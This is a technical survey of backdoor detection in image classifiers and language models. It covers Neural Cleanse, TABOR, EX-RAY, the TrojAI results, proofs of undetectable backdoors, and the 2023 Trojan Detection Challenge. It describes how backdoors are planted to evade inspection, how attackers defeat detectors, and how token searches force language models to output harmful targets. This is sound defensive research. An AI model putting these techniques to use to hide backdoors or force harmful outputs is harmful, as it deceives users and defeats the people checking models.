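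If the model has a reliable backdoor, the smallest pattern for its target class can't be larger than the attacker's trigger, because the trigger itself is one solution. Wang and colleagues therefore look for a class whose pattern is much smaller than the others. They take the median size, then the median distance from that median (MAD), and compute

anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 · MAD)

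The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The test flags a class if its index is above 2 and its pattern is smaller than the median.

In an invented example, one CIFAR-10 model has an implanted backdoor with a 3-by-3 pixel trigger for "airplane". A second model has no implanted backdoor, but a small pattern resembling antlers makes it classify most pictures as "deer".

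| Model | Airplane | Car | Bird | Cat | Deer | Dog | Frog | Horse | Ship | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 9 | 70 | 58 | 61 | 64 | 52 | 66 | 73 | 79 | 88 |
| Clean | 64 | 70 | 58 | 61 | 38 | 52 | 66 | 73 | 79 | 88 |

Both models have a median of 65 and a MAD of 7.5, so the denominator is about 11.1. The index for "airplane" in the backdoored model is 56 / 11.1, or about 5.0. The index for "deer" in the clean model is 27 / 11.1, or about 2.4, so the test flags that model too. "Truck" has an index of 2.1 in both models, but the test ignores it because its pattern is larger than the median.

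The natural pattern is four times the size of the planted one but still fails the test, because any size below about 43 fails. It would have passed if the other nine sizes had been more spread out. Chance can also cause false alarms. If sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of ordinary classes would fall below the limit, and roughly one in five clean ten-class models would have at least one such class.

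In the tests by Wang and colleagues, all six backdoored models had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were below 2. But in a backdoored face recogniser with 1,283 classes, the test also flagged 23 classes that had no backdoor. It flagged none in the clean version, so these extra flags may be a side effect of the poisoning, but with only one model of each kind, the difference could also be chance.

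Inspecting the recovered pattern doesn't show whether a backdoor is implanted or natural either, because a poisoned model often responds to patterns unlike the attacker's. In one case, the attacker's trigger had size 3,481, but the search found a pattern of size 311 in a different part of the picture.

### False alarms in clean models

The largest counts come from the TrojAI competition, in which teams had to pick out the backdoored models from a mixed collection. The training set for its second round included 552 clean models that sorted artificial traffic signs into 5 to 25 classes. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) report in *EX-RAY* that up to 40% of these clean models had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from injected ones. In one model, two classes were blue octagons that differed only in a small central symbol, so a patch resembling one sign's symbol could make the model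 mistake the other sign for it.

The 40% depends on how large a patch the search allows. Liu and colleagues used ABS, a trigger-inversion tool that looks for patches that make a model classify pictures of one particular class as another. ABS wrongly flagged 218 of the 552 clean models (39%) when patches could be up to 900 pixels, and more than 400 when they could be up to 3,200 pixels. A defender can't just choose a low limit, because the planted triggers ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels. Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 332 clean models in the same round.

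Some of these alarms probably don't reflect a usable weakness. In round 4, the teams had fewer clean pictures (two to five, down from 10 to 20), and ABS wrongly flagged 355 of 504 clean models when it searched for patches. Liu and colleagues explain that it is easy to find a pattern that works on so few pictures. Testing each pattern on fresh pictures would show whether an attacker could use it.

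Natural backdoors also occur in more realistic models. In an ordinary ImageNet classifier, Liu and colleagues found a 25-by-25-pixel patch, resembling the eye and beak of a junco, that made the model label 78% of hummingbirds as juncos. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) searched for hats, sunglasses and other accessories that would make a network identify most faces as the same person. At their chosen threshold, they flagged nearly all the backdoored networks but also half of the ten clean ones. They interpret these false alarms as inadvertent backdoors.

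### Filtering by shape and position

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, noticed that the patterns behind false alarms were often scattered, very large, or placed over the object that the model was supposed to recognise. They added penalties for these properties to the search. The penalty for scattered patterns adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values:

s(m) = Σ (mᵢ,ⱼ − mᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² + Σ (mᵢ,ⱼ − mᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)²

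An opaque 4-by-4-pixel square and 16 isolated pixels both have a size of 16, so Neural Cleanse treats them alike. But s is 8 for a square in a corner of the picture and 64 for the isolated pixels. Another penalty applies if the model can't recognise the object when the area under the pattern is blanked out. Guo and colleagues then run the outlier test on a score that combines these properties with the pattern's success rate, instead of on size alone.

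A comparison of Neural Cleanse and TABOR used 20 backdoored models and one clean model on each of two datasets, traffic signs and ImageNet photographs. Neural Cleanse missed many of the backdoors and wrongly flagged one of the two clean models, while TABOR flagged neither. But two clean models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and TABOR often flagged extra classes in the backdoored models.

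The filter also depends on assumptions about attackers. Guo and colleagues considered only geometric shapes and common symbols in the corner of a picture, reasoning that a trigger in the middle might hide the object. Warps and faint patterns that cover the whole picture don't fit this description. Nobody planted the junco patch, but it fits because it is compact and sits in the top left corner.

### Comparing the trigger with the differences between classes

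EX-RAY, a method by Liu and colleagues, examines which of the model's internal features a recovered trigger uses. Suppose the trigger makes the model classify pictures of class V as class T. A natural trigger should work through the features that normally distinguish V from T, while a planted one should mostly use other features.

Let g(x) be the features at a late layer and h the rest of the network. For a picture v of class V and a picture t of class T, EX-RAY finds the smallest mask M for which swapping the masked features also swaps the labels:

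h( (1 − M) ⊙ g(v) + M ⊙ g(t) ) = T

h( (1 − M) ⊙ g(t) + M ⊙ g(v) ) = V

It does this once with real pictures of the two classes, which gives M₁, and once with pictures of V with and without the trigger, which gives M₂. The trigger counts as natural if the masks overlap enough:

sum of min(M₁, M₂) > β · min(sum of M₁, sum of M₂)

As an invented example with five features, let M₁ be (1, 0, 0.8, 0, 0). For a natural trigger, M₂ might be (0.9, 0, 0.6, 0, 0.3). The overlap is 1.5 and both masks sum to 1.8, so the ratio is 0.83. For a planted trigger, M₂ might be (0.2, 0, 0, 1, 1), with an overlap of 0.2 and a ratio of 0.11. Setting β to 0.5 would separate the two. The search for masks doesn't always find the best answer, so EX-RAY also checks whether each mask still swaps the labels when used in place of the other. If every trigger recovered from a model counts as natural, EX-RAY treats the model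 as clean.

The table shows how many models ABS flagged before and after Liu and colleagues added EX-RAY.

| Models and trigger type | Clean models flagged | Backdoored models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygon patch | 218, then 19, of 552 | 254, then 198, of 276 |
| Round 2, colour filter | 293, then 32, of 552 | 260, then 204, of 276 |
| Round 3, polygon patch | 208, then 46, of 504 | 235, then 200, of 252 |
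| Round 3, colour filter | 334, then 39, of 504 | 213, then 149, of 252 |
| Round 4, polygon patch | 355, then 53, of 504 | 137, then 105, of 143 |
| Round 4, colour filter | 376, then 46, of 504 | 331, then 242, of 361 |
| ImageNet, patch | 7, then 0, of 17 | 7, then 7, of 7 |

EX-RAY removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms, but also up to 30% of the correct detections. For colour filters in round 3, the combined method found only 59% of the backdoored models. With Neural Cleanse in round 2, EX-RAY cut false alarms from 332 to 73 and correct detections from 180 to 127.

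EX-RAY makes mistakes when the assumption fails. In one backdoored model, the planted trigger was a red polygon, and the two classes happened to differ in border color, one red and the other white, so EX-RAY labeled the trigger natural. In one clean model, two classes were so similar that almost any small change could turn one into the other. The recovered pattern didn't resemble their real differences, so EX-RAY labeled it planted.

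An attacker can cause the first kind of mistake deliberately. Liu and colleagues trained a backdoored model to give triggered pictures nearly the same features as real pictures of the target class. At the strongest setting that still gave a usable model, their detector caught the backdoor but also flagged 13 of 20 clean models. The backdoored model's accuracy fell to 82% at that setting, from 89% at the weakest. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) describes attacks that hide a trigger among the picture's own features, so that an imprecise search tends to recover those features instead.

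### Natural backdoors in the TrojAI programme

Reese and colleagues count a clean model as a candidate for a natural backdoor if at least half of the detectors misjudged it. They found only two such models among the 72 clean ones in round 2's test set (3%), far below the 40% that Liu and colleagues report.

The counts differ partly because ABS was a single scanner with no filter, while the teams had tuned their best detectors to each round. A defender who examines an unfamiliar model shouldn't expect the lower rate. Reese and colleagues found that detectors easily overfitted to a round and were very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. A recent detector for fine-tuned language models was also sensitive to the learning rate. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), two of six clean models crossed the detection threshold, and both had been trained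 at a quarter of the usual learning rate. None crossed it after the researchers rescaled each model's weight changes to a typical size for clean models before computing the score.

Reese and colleagues compared the candidates' training settings with those of 10,000 random groups of clean models to find out what the candidates had in common. In round 4, only the strength of adversarial training stood out, and it tended to be higher in the candidates. In round 5, which used text classifiers, half of the candidates had been trained on the same one of 11 datasets, a collection of Amazon grocery reviews. These patterns did not appear in every round. The comparison also doesn't show that any candidate had a working trigger, since the detectors may have been inaccurate on unusual models.

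In a second experiment, the researchers searched for triggers directly by optimising patches on the traffic-sign models of round 11. They placed the patches either on the sign or in the background, in three sizes. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of it, as the planted polygons did. Large background patches worked on both clean and backdoored models, because the models treated the patch as the main sign.

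Some small patches on signs worked more than 80% of the time on backdoored models. When the attacker had planted a trigger for the starting class, 73% of these patches led to that trigger's target class, so the search had apparently found the backdoor. No small patch worked more than 80% of the time if it shared neither its starting class nor its target class with a planted trigger. These patches had similar success rates on clean and backdoored models, while the planted triggers worked almost every time.

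Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack and that natural triggers did not appear to distort the competition's scores. The first conclusion fits small patches on these signs, but it may not hold elsewhere, since Tao and colleagues found natural patches that worked 88% of the time on average in ordinary CIFAR-10 models. The second conclusion has less support, because only one of the 108 clean models in round 11 was a candidate. The experiment can't show whether working natural triggers caused the false alarms in rounds that had many.

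The researchers also looked for ordinary circumstances that affect the errors of a satellite image classifier. For military facilities, the error rate between 8 and 9 o'clock differed from the rate at other times, with a z-score of −14.3, but they had picked the time window with the largest score out of many. A large z-score also shows only that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the difference itself may be small. An attacker might be able to exploit some of these weaknesses, for example by building a football pitch at a military base so that a model classifies the base as a school.

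### Acting on a positive result

Most models that people download are presumably clean, so even a fairly accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 models have a backdoor, and that ABS with EX-RAY performs as it did on round 2's polygon triggers. It would flag about 72 backdoored models and 341 clean ones, so only about one alarm in six would be correct. With ABS alone, about one alarm in 43 would be correct.

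A defender can learn more by testing the pattern on other models trained independently on the same data, since natural triggers often transfer to such models and planted ones normally don't. The test fails if the shared data contain the poison, and it requires models for comparison. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) raises a similar objection to detectors that need known clean models to set their thresholds, arguing that a defender who has a clean model for the task could simply use it. But a comparison model can be useful even if it isn't accurate enough to deploy.

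It makes more sense to judge a backdoor's danger by how well its trigger works on new images and how easily someone could use it in practice than by its origin. Liu and colleagues recommend rejecting models with planted backdoors and using those with natural ones cautiously, but this advice doesn't help when the origin is unknown, and an attacker can exploit a reliable natural trigger too. A hat that gets strangers through a face-recognition gate is a security problem whether or not anyone planted the backdoor. Evidence about the origin matters more for deciding whether to trust the model's supplier. Wang and colleagues similarly consider classes wrongly flagged as backdoored a useful warning, because images are easier to push into those classes than into others.

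Rejecting the model is the safest response if a replacement exists, but Wang and colleagues note that some users have neither the training data nor another supplier. A user who repairs the model can't assume that the first trigger recovered is the only one. When Guo and colleagues planted two triggers for the same class, both TABOR and Neural Cleanse recovered only one. After the researchers repaired the models against that trigger, TABOR found the second in the traffic-sign model but not in the ImageNet model, and Neural Cleanse found it in neither. Reese and colleagues say that no current repair guarantees complete removal, and recommend combining checks on a model's source with input filtering and continued monitoring.

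### Hardening against both kinds

The origin of a backdoor would matter less if one repair reliably removed both kinds. Wang and colleagues report that their repairs can patch every vulnerable class, whether or not an attacker targeted it. But researchers disagree about which kind is harder to remove. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which conventional defensive training removed most natural backdoors but not planted ones.

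Liu and colleagues found the opposite when they fine-tuned CIFAR-10 models on images that carried the recovered trigger and the correct label. In five backdoored models, the average size of the smallest working trigger rose from 19 to 97, and accuracy fell by 1.0 percentage point. In five clean models, the size rose only from 25.8 to 60.2, and accuracy fell by 2.8 points. This finding and the earlier one could both be right, because training against perturbations in general differs from training against one recovered pattern.

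Adversarial training can also make detection harder. According to Liu and colleagues, the organisers of TrojAI introduced it in round 3 to suppress natural triggers, and ABS then raised fewer false alarms for a given patch size. But in later rounds, the clean models that most detectors misclassified tended to be those with the strongest adversarial training. Weng and colleagues found that adversarial training can strengthen a planted patch trigger if the training data are poisoned.

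Even a repair that stopped every small patch wouldn't show whether the supplier can be trusted. Someone who planted one backdoor may have planted another that the repair doesn't cover, such as one triggered by a warp, or may have tampered with other models the customer uses.

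## Theoretical limits on telling the two apart

Two theoretical results limit what any detector can do, though better detectors may make fewer mistakes than EX-RAY or Neural Cleanse. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) considers a defender who inspects the training data, which may contain nothing that separates poison from natural patterns. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a defender who inspects the finished model, whose weights may contain evidence that nobody can extract in a reasonable time.

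### Poisoned data that could be natural

Suppose a collection of animal photographs includes 200 cats in hats and no other animals in hats. The photographer's cats may have often worn hats, or an attacker may have added them so that a model would later classify any animal in a hat as a cat. If the pixels and labels are identical in both cases, a detector that uses only the data must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong in one of them. To do better, the defender must know something that isn't in the data, such as how often cats wear hats, or assume something about attackers.

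Khaddaj and colleagues support this argument with examples rather than a theorem. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cats in ImageNet without changing the labels. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the model's predictions towards "cat". A model trained on unmodified ImageNet can also predict "tennis ball" when a tennis ball is added to a picture, although that prediction is defensible because the picture now contains one.

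Every defence therefore assumes something, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, but a trigger such as a hat can be large. Methods that look for outliers among a network's internal features assume that poisoned images produce those outliers. Another method assumes that poisoned images don't help the model classify clean ones, but they may help if they are correctly labelled.

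### The strongest feature in the data

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data set. For them, a feature φ is anything that an image either has or lacks. They measure its strength by how much one more training image with the feature changes the model:

g(k) = average margin on images with φ when the training set contains exactly k images with φ

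s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

The margin is how far the score for an image's given label exceeds the scores for the other labels, measured on images left out of training. In an invented example, training on 200 poisoned images raises the margin on triggered images from −4 to 6, an average strength of 0.05 per image. Training on 200 images with grass raises the margin on grassy images from 3 to 3.5, an average strength of 0.0025 per image.

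An effective backdoor needs a low margin g(0) with no poisoned images, since otherwise the trigger would work without poison, and a high margin g(p) with all p poisoned images. The margin must therefore rise steeply somewhere in between. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a natural feature stronger than the attacker's trigger would make a better trigger, and that there would then be no reason for a defence to single out the attacker's.

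To find the strongest feature without knowing what it is, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10 training set and estimated how much each training image raises the margin on every other image. Poisoned images should raise one another's margins a great deal, so the method searches for the group with the largest total mutual effect. If the trigger is the strongest feature by a wide enough margin and the estimates are accurate enough, this group consists of exactly the poisoned images. Finding it exactly is too slow, so the researchers used repeated local searches, which aren't guaranteed to find it. They then removed the 10% of images that the searches selected most often (20% in one experiment) and trained a new model.

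They tested the method on eight attacks, half with wrong labels and half with correct ones. Without a defence, accuracy on triggered images ranged from 10.7% to 75.6%. With the defence, it was at least 83.1% and always within a point of accuracy on clean images, which fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. An earlier method, ISPL, did slightly better on six of the attacks but reached only 71.3% on triggered images in another.

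The assumption failed in one experiment because too many images were poisoned. With 5% of the images poisoned, a random half of the training set still contained about 1,250 of them. The networks had learned the trigger so thoroughly that one more poisoned image made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was about zero. Strength separated poisoned from clean images with an AUC of only 0.61, compared with at least 0.97 in the other seven experiments. Training on random 30% subsets raised it to 0.99. A defender wouldn't know in advance which subset size to use, and trying several would mean training many more networks.

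This method also can't show whether anyone tampered with the data, because it removes a fixed share of the images even from a clean data set. When 1.5% of the images are poisoned, at least 4,250 of the 5,000 images it removes are clean.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues describe a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest firm. The firm keeps a secret key, with which it can alter a few minor details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test T can tell the backdoored model h̃ from an honestly trained model h:

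| P(T flags h̃) − P(T flags h) | ≈ 0

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the model. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test that only submits inputs and reads the outputs can tell the backdoored model from a clean one. It is white-box undetectable if this is also true of efficient tests with access to the whole model, including every weight.

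Black-box undetectability is possible for any classifier. The attacker adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest, and changes the classifier's output if so. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature, so no feasible set of queries will reveal the component. This requires only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, an inspector who reads the weights may notice the signature checker.

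For white-box undetectability, Goldwasser and colleagues use a network with one hidden layer of random features, which sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of

Σ wᵢ · cos( 2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ) )

An honest trainer draws each vector gᵢ from a normal distribution and fits only the output weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer picks a secret vector k and draws vectors gᵢ that look normally distributed but for which ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the input then shifts every cosine by half a period and reverses its sign, so the predicted class flips. For example, if ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ is 0.1, the cosine term is 0.81. If adding k raises the sum to 2.6, the term becomes −0.81.

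Distinguishing these vectors from ordinary normally distributed ones is a problem called continuous learning with errors. It is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe the lattice problem has no efficient solution.

Because this construction's trigger is always k, anyone who sees one input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other and reuse the result. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) proves that, whatever the training method, a backdoor can be white-box undetectable without being reusable in this way. But the proof requires honest suppliers to scramble their networks too, using indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that is still far too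 slow for practical use.

### Differences from natural adversarial examples

Goldwasser and colleagues list four ways in which their backdoors differ from adversarial examples that arise naturally:

- An attacker can plant the backdoor even if the honest training method produces models with no adversarial examples.
- Using the backdoor requires the key, whereas anyone can look for natural adversarial examples.
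- Checking that the supplier ran the agreed training program on the agreed data doesn't rule out the backdoor, because the attacker only has to tamper with the random numbers.
- The trigger is much smaller. With d input values, its length is about d^ε for some small ε > 0, compared with about √d for natural adversarial examples.

If d is 3,072, as in CIFAR-10, and ε is 0.1, these lengths are about 2.2 and 55, ignoring constant factors. But √d comes from a general argument that random points are likely to lie within roughly that distance of a class boundary, and natural adversarial perturbations can be much shorter. Tanay and colleagues' unedited SVHN network had the same number of inputs, and its median perturbation length was 1.5. The difference in size may therefore not hold for ordinary image classifiers.

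The key to the random-feature network's backdoor may also give its owner no advantage over other attackers, even if the backdoor is impossible to detect. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

### Certifying robustness

Suppose a training method always produced perfectly robust models, and an attacker could plant an undetectable backdoor in them. Every input to a backdoored model would have an adversarial example, yet no efficient test could distinguish the backdoored model from a robust one. An efficient test that certified robust models would therefore certify backdoored models almost as often, so one that never certified a vulnerable model would have to reject nearly all the robust ones.

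For tests that only query a model, this limit applies to every training method, because the signature construction works with any of them. For tests that inspect the weights, it applies only where a white-box undetectable backdoor exists. The random-feature network illustrates the limit poorly because outsiders can find adversarial examples in its backdoored version. The same search must succeed about as often on the clean version, or it would reveal which model had the backdoor, so the clean version is not robust either.

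A customer could still gain assurance against backdoors by controlling the training, including its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply these numbers, or that several servers generate them jointly. This works when the supplier provides only computing power, but is much harder when the customer also depends on the supplier's expertise.

### A sparse signal hidden in a trained classifier

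Researchers have since tried to extend these results to more realistic networks. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, start from a finished image classifier and edit only its fully connected final layers. They choose a secret direction s with few non-zero entries, about √d of d, and change selected columns of weights from w to

w + η + ξ·s

Here η is random noise added to every weight in the column, and ξ is a random number that sets how strongly the column responds to s. The attacker optimises a trigger that changes each colour value by at most 24/255 and pushes the image's features along s. The edited layers then carry this signal to the target class.

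They prove that telling this model from one with only the noise η is at least as hard as sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the problem of detecting slightly higher variance along an unknown sparse direction. Sparse PCA is presumed hard because the planted clique problem, finding a small, fully connected group of nodes hidden in a random graph, is presumed hard. The proof covers networks that end in fully connected layers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers.

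The table gives average results from ten runs per setting. The noise-only models show how often the trigger works without the backdoor.

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, noise only | Clean accuracy, backdoored | Trigger success, noise only | Trigger success, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 80.0% | 74.1% | 0.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 1.8% | 93.5% |
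| CIFAR-10, ViT | 97.5% | 97.3% | 18.8% | 99.6% |
| SVHN, ConvNet | 90.9% | 85.2% | 29.0% | 75.5% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 0.9% | 80.4% |
| SVHN, ViT | 96.9% | 95.5% | 0.4% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB, ConvNet | 88.6% | 80.8% | 12.4% | 75.0% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 2.8% | 60.8% |
| GTSRB, ViT | 98.0% | 97.6% | 1.2% | 70.8% |

The backdoored ResNets were 7 to 9 points less accurate than the noise-only models, whose accuracy varied by only about half a point between runs. An inspector who knew what accuracy to expect could probably flag most of them without looking for a trigger. This is consistent with the theorem, which establishes only that a test's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider. It gives no figure for any particular width, so little follows from it about networks of this size.

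Eggen and colleagues object that the noise-only model isn't a natural comparison, since ordinary training doesn't produce it. Choudhary and colleagues had already argued that a sound detector must call it clean because it gives nearly the same answers as the original model. That is reasonable for a backdoor detector. But a customer who only wants to know whether somebody altered the weights could look for the added noise and reject both models, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

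Choudhary and colleagues also tried three existing detectors. The share of models flagged differed between backdoored and noise-only models by an average of 14 percentage points for Neural Cleanse, 1 for FeatureRE and 21 for UNICORN. UNICORN's difference reached 50 points in two of the nine settings. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning, the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time on the CIFAR-10 ConvNet and ViT, but only 3.1% of the time on the SVHN ResNet-18.

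### Hiding from tests with unlimited computing power

Bogdanov and colleagues describe a backdoor that is hard to detect even with unlimited computing time. It lets the attacker change an input without changing the model's output much, whereas the backdoors discussed so far send inputs to a target class. The attacker could use this to produce false matches or hide a change that a system should detect.

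The attacker picks a secret vector z whose entries are all +1 or −1, then draws the rows of the first layer from a normal distribution, restricted to rows whose dot product with z is close to zero. The rest of training proceeds as usual. Adding z to an input changes each value by 1 but barely affects the first layer's output.

If the first layer has n = 10,000 inputs and m = 100 outputs, adding an arbitrary vector of this kind would typically change each output by about √n = 100. Adding the planted vector changes each output by only about √n / 2^(n/m), or 100 / 2¹⁰⁰, ignoring constants. Rounding in ordinary 32-bit weights would make this reduction far weaker. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that no test can distinguish the planted layer from a clean one with an advantage much above √(m/n), which is 0.1 here. A simple test comes close to that limit by adding up the squared weights, which are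 slightly smaller on average in the planted layer.

The theorem covers deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be random, stay fixed during training, and have fewer outputs than inputs. The later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, which excludes the standard ReLU activation but allows "leaky" versions. The inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. In a small demonstration on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the network's internal representations of an ankle boot and its altered copy were much closer together than those of two different ankle boots. The researchers present this as a proof of concept, and it does not cover any standard classifier.

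### Directions that the model has already learned

Eggen and colleagues create a backdoor by strengthening a direction that a ResNet-18 or vision transformer has already learned. They prove nothing about whether it can be detected. The sparse-PCA proof doesn't apply, because nobody knows the distribution of trained weights and an inspector could estimate the direction from the model itself. They conjecture that detection is impractical for inspectors who have no clean model for comparison, because trained networks contain many strong directions even without a backdoor.

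The experiments covered three sets of medical images as well as CIFAR-10. For a ResNet-18 trained on blood cell images, the trigger made the model classify one cell type as another 96% of the time with the backdoor and 19% without it. For a transformer trained on tissue images, the rates were 100% and 96%, so the backdoor added little. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all 16 settings, unsurprisingly, because it looks for triggers that work on images of every class and these were optimised for only one.

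This backdoor also blurs the distinction between implanted and natural weaknesses. An attacker edited the weights, but EX-RAY would probably classify the trigger as natural because the trigger works through features that normally separate the two classes.

### If the cryptographic assumptions fail

Several of these results assume that certain problems are hard, which nobody has proved, so a new algorithm could undermine some of the results. The random-feature construction and the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues rely on problems over arbitrary lattices. Many practical encryption systems use lattices with extra algebraic structure, and an attack that exploits that structure would not necessarily affect either backdoor.

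An efficient algorithm for problems on arbitrary lattices would invalidate the proof that the random-feature backdoor is undetectable. It would also invalidate the proof that, with the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, only the key's owner can find pairs of inputs with such similar outputs. That backdoor would still be undetectable, because this part of their theorem doesn't depend on lattices. An algorithm slightly slower than polynomial time would not affect their main theorem, but it would invalidate a variant for networks whose first layer has a single output, because the variant needs a stronger assumption.

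Lattice algorithms would not directly affect the backdoor of Choudhary and colleagues, which depends on sparse PCA. Algorithms much faster than exhaustive search already exist for sparse PCA, which is one reason the theorem shows only that the distinguishing advantage shrinks, not that it is negligible, as cryptographers usually require.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) argues that a defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding out whether there is one, just as washing your hands removes germs you can't see.

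They illustrate the idea with a program P that adds and subtracts modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y safely, they pick a random number u and compute (x + u) + (y − u), using P for all three operations. With n = 100, x = 7, y = 5 and u = 40, P should return 47, 65 and then 12, since 47 + 65 = 112. P never computes 7 + 5 directly, so the method can work even if P gets that input wrong. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time, and taking the most common answer over many values of u makes an error very unlikely.

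However, an attacker can choose where to put the errors. In this example, an attacker could defeat the correction by making P wrong on every pair that adds up to 12, even though those pairs make up only 1% of additions. A defence against a deliberate backdoor therefore needs more carefully chosen queries and a proof that it works wherever the errors are.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a defender can get essentially the same answers from a model whether or not it has a backdoor, if the task's correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial of the inputs. The defender asks the model about random inputs that each look like ordinary data, then combines the answers to work out the answer for the input of interest. For another group of tasks, which includes shallow decision trees, the method produces an entire clean model with the same guarantee. The method requires no access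 to the weights and no assumptions about them.

But the defender has to know that the task has this simple structure, and nobody has shown that the rule separating frogs from airplanes is close to a low-degree polynomial in the pixels. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work on practical models.

Fine-tuning and randomised smoothing offer weaker guarantees. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any network, by adding one layer, so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent doesn't change its weights. Fine-tuning would then leave a backdoor untouched. They also analyse randomised smoothing, which averages the model's answers over noisy copies of an input. Smoothing removes the effect of any trigger much smaller than the noise, but more noise lowers accuracy, and an attacker who knows the noise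 level can use a larger trigger. An attacker who wants a wrong answer on one input can also corrupt the model's answers on everything near it. The 2024 method avoids this by querying the model on inputs spread across the whole range of ordinary data.

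## Planted and accidental triggers in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. According to *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the trigger for a backdoor can be a particular word or phrase, a writing style or a sentence structure. The attacker may want the trigger to produce a fixed sentence, insecure code, hostile remarks about a topic, or answers to harmful requests that the model normally refuses. These outputs don't belong to a list of classes, so there is no single target class and no target-class share to measure.

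The search for triggers also changes because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed in the small steps that PGD takes. Search methods instead swap whole tokens and keep the swaps that bring the output closer to the goal. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 4 × 10⁶⁷ possible strings of 15 tokens.

A search for trigger strings can succeed even on a model without a backdoor, so a string that forces an output from a suspect model may have nothing to do with a backdoor. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) describes making unpoisoned, safety-trained Llama 2 models begin their replies by agreeing to harmful requests. The models often refused later in the same reply, so forcing a few words is easier than forcing a behaviour.

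### The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition whose organisers fine-tuned Pythia, a family of open language models, to contain 1,000 backdoors, with ten triggers for each of 100 target strings. In one pair, a harmless sentence about investing made the model output a command that alters system files. Participants received the original, unpoisoned model, all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

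The competition used two scores, both based on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 1 how many words and short word sequences two texts share:

recall for one target = average, over its planted triggers y, of the highest BLEU(x, y) among the submitted strings x

REASR = average of BLEU(text the model produces after a submitted string, target)

Recall measures whether a participant found the planted triggers. REASR, the reverse-engineered attack success rate, measures whether the submitted strings make the model produce the target, even if they don't match the planted triggers.

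| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences resembling the known triggers | 0.14–0.17 | – |
| UAT, the organisers' baseline with the highest recall | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, public version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winning strings forced nearly every target but resembled the planted triggers no more than random sentences did. Straznickas and colleagues, who won one of the tracks, explain that the planted triggers were usually not the strings that forced the targets most strongly. When they started their search from a planted trigger, it found a better string nearby about 67% of the time in the smaller test model and 94.5% of the time in an earlier version of that model. The organisers had used a form of adversarial training to make the triggers harder to find, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

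A search that optimizes only for the strength of the effect will therefore usually move away from the planted trigger, even if it starts there. REASR gives full credit to the string the search finds instead. Running the same search on the original Pythia would show how many targets the search could force without a backdoor.

The poisoning appears to have affected more than the planted pairs. Searches for one target went much faster when they started from the planted trigger of an unrelated target than from random tokens or ordinary text, and some needed only one to three steps. Straznickas and colleagues suspect that the backdoors had become connected inside the model. Another possibility is that a trigger for one computer command makes other commands more likely.

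*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) revisits these results and proposes that the gap between the two scores grows with model size, but does not test this.

### Universal triggers in safety-trained models

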